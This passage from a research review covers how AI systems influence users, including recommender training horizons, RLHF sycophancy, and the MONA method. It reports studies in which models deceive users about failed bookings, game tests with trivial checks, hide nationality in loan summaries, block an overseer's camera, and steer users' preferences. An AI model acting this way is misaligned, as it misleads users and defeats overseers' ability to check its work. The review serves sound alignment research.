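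Then 30 people drove in a simulator, merging 20 times against each of the three versions. They learned to take advantage of the predictable car and got further as the merges went on. The switching car held them back significantly more than the predictable one, and did not differ significantly from the car that was always unpredictable. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Car | Trust | Comfort | Tension or unease |
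|---|---|---|---|
| Always predictable | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Always keeps the driver guessing | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Switching restored some of the trust lost to unpredictability, and the gain over the car that was always unpredictable was statistically significant. But the switching car's rating of 3 is still below the midpoint of the scale, and people felt as tense with it as with the least trusted car.

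The researchers also ran the switching controller on a real electric vehicle, which merged successfully in ten repeated encounters with a human driver. This shows that the controller can run fast enough to use on a vehicle, but provides little evidence of how most drivers would adapt to it.

### Influence that helps the person

A robot can also learn how to help people by influencing them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that cooks with someone without knowing which dish she wants to make. Many recipes start the same way. Pancakes and muffins both need batter, for instance, so the robot learns little from watching her mix it.

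The robot looks for "critical decision points", which are situations where different goals would lead her to do different things next. For each situation, it compares the actions it would expect from her under every pair of possible goals and adds up the differences. It then plans several moves ahead, weighing what it would learn against progress on the meal.

Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to be making pancakes or muffins, and it helps her finish the batter early. If she would reach for a frying pan 90% of the time when making pancakes and 10% of the time when making muffins, seeing her take the pan raises the probability of pancakes from 50% to 90%. The robot can now start on the right next step.

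In tests with up to 30 possible meals, the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods, which reduced duplicated and conflicting work. A robot that sought information with less regard for the person's goal took many wrong actions, so a robot needs to balance learning with helping.

The same method can work against the person. Ghose and colleagues used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot steered a human-controlled hider towards places where her next move would reveal her strategy. This robot caught the hider faster than a robot that explored at random or simply chased her when she was visible.

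Influence may last longer when it helps people do what they already want to do. *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026) followed one person through five sessions of interval training with a robot that set the running pace. His ratings of the robot's helpfulness and of his trust in it stayed fairly stable over the 11 km he ran. One runner is far too few to show that such influence lasts, and stable ratings don't prove that he kept following the pace. But he had less reason than the drivers to learn to avoid the robot, because keeping up with it was the purpose of his training, while the drivers lost points by yielding to the car.

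## How the training horizon decides whether an AI system steers its users

The robot cars in the driving experiments influenced people because their designers built them to. A recommender or chatbot can learn to steer its users without anyone intending it, if training rewards the system for what those users do later.

Any such system affects its users. A news feed changes what people know and care about even if it picks stories at random. The training horizon, which is how long after an action a reward can still be credited to it, determines whether the system also has an incentive to pick stories for their later effects. If the horizon ends at the next click, the system gets no credit for the extra visits when a story turns an occasional reader into a daily one. If the horizon covers a month of use, the system gets a lot of credit for showing that story, and training makes it more likely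 to show others like it.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a system's results but the learning algorithm wouldn't find it, even with unlimited training. A short horizon can hide the incentive to change people's preferences. This differs from rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, because it leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

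### The same recommender at different horizons

Suppose a site can show a new user one of three things today. A useful article keeps her reading for 10 minutes, and she reads for 10 minutes on every later day. Clickbait keeps her reading for 12 minutes, but it disappoints her, and she reads for only 7 minutes a day afterwards. The first part of a conspiracy series keeps her reading for only 3 minutes, but it draws her in, and she reads for 13 minutes a day from then on. The table shows her total reading time in minutes.

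| Days that count | Useful article | Clickbait | Conspiracy series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | **12** | 3 |
| 2 | **20** | 19 | 16 |
| 3 | **30** | 26 | 29 |
| 4 | 40 | 33 | **42** |
| 10 | 100 | 75 | **120** |

A recommender trained to maximize reading time on the first day would show clickbait. With a horizon of two or three days it would show the useful article, and with four or more it would show the conspiracy series. No horizon is safe in general, because reading time is only a rough measure of what is good for the reader.

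Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use similar cases to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether short or long horizons were safer. A longer horizon gives an agent time to influence users over several rounds and to make up for any reward lost at the start by doing so. But it also exposes harm that appears late, as with clickbait. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

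They also prove that permanently changing what a person wants is the best policy over any sufficiently long horizon if the agent's average reward per round is higher after the change than it could ever be without it. A long enough horizon makes up for any reward lost at the start, because that loss occurs only once. The theorem assumes that the person's reactions are fully predictable and that each round's reward is judged by what she wants at that moment.

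### Recommenders in simulation and in use

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had compared the two kinds of training on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users picked from the items the recommender offered, and their tastes drifted towards tastes that the offers seemed likely to satisfy. The researchers made choices less random in two regions of the circle, so users there were easier to serve.

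One recommender maximized engagement with the next item, and another maximized total engagement. A third also optimized for the long term, but its reward included how well the items suited the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random.

| Score | Next item only | Total engagement | Total engagement, with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
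| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same items, judged by original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same items, judged by tastes under random offers | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by steering users into one region of taste. By the users' original standards, the result was worth almost nothing. The myopic recommender also moved users in that direction, though less, without planning to influence them.

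The added terms largely prevented this, but they reduced engagement by 30%, to slightly below the myopic recommender's level. A company that sells advertising might not accept that. The third recommender's good scores in the lower rows are also less impressive than they look, because its training maximized them directly.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. A real company also can't observe users' tastes and would have to estimate them from clicks. When the researchers did this, they estimated that the far-sighted recommender scored 1.28 by users' original tastes, when the true score was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, but an auditor relying on them would have underestimated the damage.

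Experiments on real platforms mostly measure how much people use them, so they provide little evidence about how people's preferences change. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports tests at Pinterest, a site for collecting images, in which recommendations earned extra credit for what users did afterwards. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. Another reward favoured items that introduced people to a new way of using the site, and the share of weekly users who used it in at least two ways rose by 0.18%.

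These effects are tiny, though on a large platform they involve many people. Optimizing the second reward is steering in the plain sense, because the system scores higher when it broadens what people come back for. Usage figures can't show whether people are glad of this. With one of the rewards, average results on the home feed improved while retention among less active users got worse, so the average can mislead even a company that cares only about use.

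### Chatbots trained on single replies

Developers commonly adjust chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare possible replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, objects that these comparisons cover a single session and favour whatever feels supportive at the time, often agreement. The resulting habit of telling people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. Sycophancy does not require a long training horizon, because the reply and its rating belong to the same round.

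Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had a small Llama model talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process several times. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few repetitions, even though the conversations had only one or two turns.

In one test, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began talking people out of the trip.

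Williams and colleagues' advice test comes closer to steering. A simulated user considers doing something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, and acts on the model's first reply before rating the rest of the conversation. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so training rewarded the first reply for ratings that came later. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that the setup is unrealistic because it assumes that harmful choices please people.

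A model can learn to steer users harmfully even if only a small minority would reward it. In a therapy test, the model encouraged destructive behaviour only in users whose background suggested that they would reward it, even when these were 2% of the total, and gave everyone else normal advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely changed, and mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the data, did little to prevent the behaviour.

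The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. Training was unstable at that length, so the method may have failed to find better long plans. Their study is evidence that short-horizon training can do serious damage, but it doesn't settle whether longer horizons do more.

### What happens over long conversations

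Two more recent studies followed chatbots over ten turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used 500 scenarios in which a simulated user kept pushing for a preferred answer. Leading models either drifted towards agreement or became cold and detached. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that repeated objections made models more likely to support what a user wanted at that moment over the user's own long-term goal.

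Neither study compared training horizons, so the results don't establish that long-horizon training causes such drift. A chatbot trained only on single replies could drift in the same way by giving in a little to each new message.

Logs of real conversations suggest what a longer training horizon might reward if the goal were to increase use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot falsely claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer.

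These are correlations, and a lonely person may both attract romantic messages and stay longer. But if a developer rewarded replies by the length of the conversation that followed, training on past logs would favour romantic messages and claims of sentience whether or not they had caused anyone to stay.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

A longer horizon can also reduce sycophancy. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. A language model playing the customer rated one version's conversations as soon as they ended, and rated the other's only after being shown a simulation of the purchase and its result. The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots to look for products that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

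| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once they knew the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value to the customer is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People liked both chatbots equally at first. The one trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false claims about the products, and on average its customers would have been better off buying nothing.

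Liang and colleagues argue that a person who rates a reply immediately is rating a forecast of its outcome, which the reply itself can distort. Rating in hindsight works well when a chatbot helps someone buy a television, because the customer's requirement is fixed before the chat and no reply can change a screen's resolution. A chatbot that gives career advice can change both the outcome and the standard by which the person later judges it, so her satisfaction in hindsight may itself result from steering.

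### Keeping the horizon short

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach. They are concerned with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. They worry especially about multi-step plans, because an overseer may not recognise one even while watching it unfold.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

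$$r_{\text{now}}(s,a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s,a).$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for the current step. The second is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, whereas the future term in the Bellman equation depends on what actually happens later. A clever plan that the overseer can't understand therefore earns no extra credit. A system trained this way can still be far-sighted, as long as its plans look sensible to the overseer.

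Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

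In the second, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. Given the same figures, it described one applicant's finances neutrally when she was Welsh and more doubtfully when she was English. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and made about the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality.

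The third test was a simple grid world in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but a fully myopic agent didn't. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, the myopic agent often failed at the task itself and needed a somewhat longer horizon. Even then, the agent did the task well without cheating over a range of horizons.

None of these tests involved steering a person. They support using short horizons with users only if the same reasoning applies to steering people, which seems likely for plans that unfold over many conversations. MONA offers no protection against flattery within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The agent even has an incentive to make its overseer too optimistic about the current action.

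MONA also reduces performance. The MONA paper gives the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved the move in advance, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. For this reason, the paper advises against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, on the grounds that developers could still detect and correct their failures, and intends it for much more capable systems.

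Farquhar and colleagues, unlike Liang and colleagues, would also rather rely on forecasts than on hindsight, and find other ways to deal with flattery. If ratings depend on real or simulated results, an agent can again earn credit for a plan that produces good ratings in a way nobody understands. The choice seems to depend on whether the overseer's forecast or the later result is easier to corrupt, and in the shopping study the forecast was clearly easier.

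### How a long horizon can return

A developer can use a myopic algorithm and still end up with a far-sighted system, most simply through the reward. If the reward's approval term equalled the future term in the Bellman equation, the myopic algorithm would make the same choice as a far-sighted one. A recommender that maximizes "clicks now plus predicted visits next month" therefore has a horizon of a month, even if its algorithm treats every page view as a separate problem.

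Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in the loan test. They replaced the overseer's judgement with the result when a separate, fixed model read the summary and made the decision. The agent was still myopic, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led that model to take nationality into account. This is the MONA experiment closest to steering a person, because the agent influenced another party's choice.

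Selection among versions of an AI system can also lead it to steer its users. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −½. A discount factor of 0 gives the next round no weight, so the learner should defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

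The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although neither the reward nor the discount factor had changed. Those that happened to cooperate scored higher because of their own earlier moves, so the training kept and copied them. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

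Something similar could happen at a company that trains recommenders on clicks but keeps the version with the best monthly retention. With only a few versions, the effect is probably weak, because the company can only choose among behaviors that have already arisen by chance.

In a toy news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only once accuracy was above 60%, so a weak system may pass a safety check that a stronger one would fail.

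Even without selection, a myopic learner can pick up a long-term habit. Krueger and colleagues ran a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 on the same game, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It estimated the value of cooperating mostly from periods when its previous move had usually been cooperative too, and the value of defecting mostly from worse periods. It therefore credited its current move with the effects of earlier ones. A trustee who repeats an action in blocks discovers its effect on investments in much the same way.

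Repeated retraining could produce the same confusion in a chatbot. By the fifth version, the ratings come partly from people the first four versions have influenced. If those versions made people fonder of flattery, flattery will earn better ratings from them than it would from new users. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this case, and the size of the effect would depend on how much chatbots change people's tastes.

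As a remedy, they propose rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, a different learner gets the benefit. Rotation reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, but it didn't work well in the toy news recommender.

### Planning for the user's benefit

Some help is only possible with a longer horizon. A tutor who gives a hint instead of a satisfying answer may frustrate the pupil now but save her an hour next week. Suppose a chatbot gets a request with two equally likely meanings. If it is rewarded for single replies, it will guess, because a guess is right half the time and a clarifying question is worth nothing by itself, even though the question would allow a correct answer in the next turn.

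In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to account for how its replies affect later turns in a conversation. They simulated how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewarded the reply according to the result. The reward combined success at the user's task with a score for engagement and a penalty for making the user read and write too much. Simulating two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

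In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words, without giving details. One reply guesses at the details and provides code, and another asks what the user needs. A judge of helpfulness prefers the code. A score for immediate success gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question includes no code. Only the reward that counts later turns of the conversation clearly favours the question.

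The researchers then had 201 people write documents with the trained model, the original model, or the original with instructions to ask more questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the plain original. Ratings of the original fell during longer conversations. One participant complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

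The model also learned to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. People complained that it asked for information they had already given.

The training used a language model to play the user, which may not prepare a chatbot for real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users became highly sycophantic from their first response, while real users' sycophancy rose only gently. Between real people and chatbots, sycophancy on each side encouraged it on the other. With simulated users, a chatbot became less sycophantic when the user became more so. A system trained in simulation might therefore never encounter the mutual escalation it has to avoid with real people. In the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues, an agent trained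 against the wrong learner lost most of its influence, but a chatbot trained on unrealistic users could also harm the people it was meant to help.

CollabLLM is trained with a longer horizon than ordinary chatbots and appears to be better for its users. One reason is that its reward depends mainly on a goal the user brings to the conversation, and the simulation ends after a few turns. If the reward were the number of conversations next month, the same method could teach a chatbot to leave part of every problem unsolved.

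### When influence changes what the person wants

Measuring success by the user's own goal works only while the goal stays the same. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He would value the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who values each later one at +100. If the AI stops showing them to him, he returns to his original views.

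The paper compares eight standards for what the AI should do. The table applies five of them to Bob, assuming that he starts with his original views and that doing nothing is worth 0.

| What counts | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His view at each moment | Converts him if there are at least three rounds | Rewards making him easier to please |
| His view at the end | Converts him, even in a single round | Ignores everything he wanted before |
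| His view at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep a Bob who began as a believer from ever changing his mind |
| The current round only | Leaves him alone | Would still choose clickbait |
| Every possible Bob must be at least as well off as without the AI | Leaves him alone | Often rules out any action at all |

Relying on people's original wishes can also make them miserable. In another example from the paper, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the AI keeps pushing him because his original self would have approved.

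The rewards alone don't determine which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues note that we can keep the mathematics of Bob's case but change the story so that the influence seems desirable. A child who hates music lessons and later loves playing could have the same rewards as Bob, yet few people would object to her teacher's influence. The researchers conclude that each of the eight standards either permits influence that people may not want or forbids too much. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.
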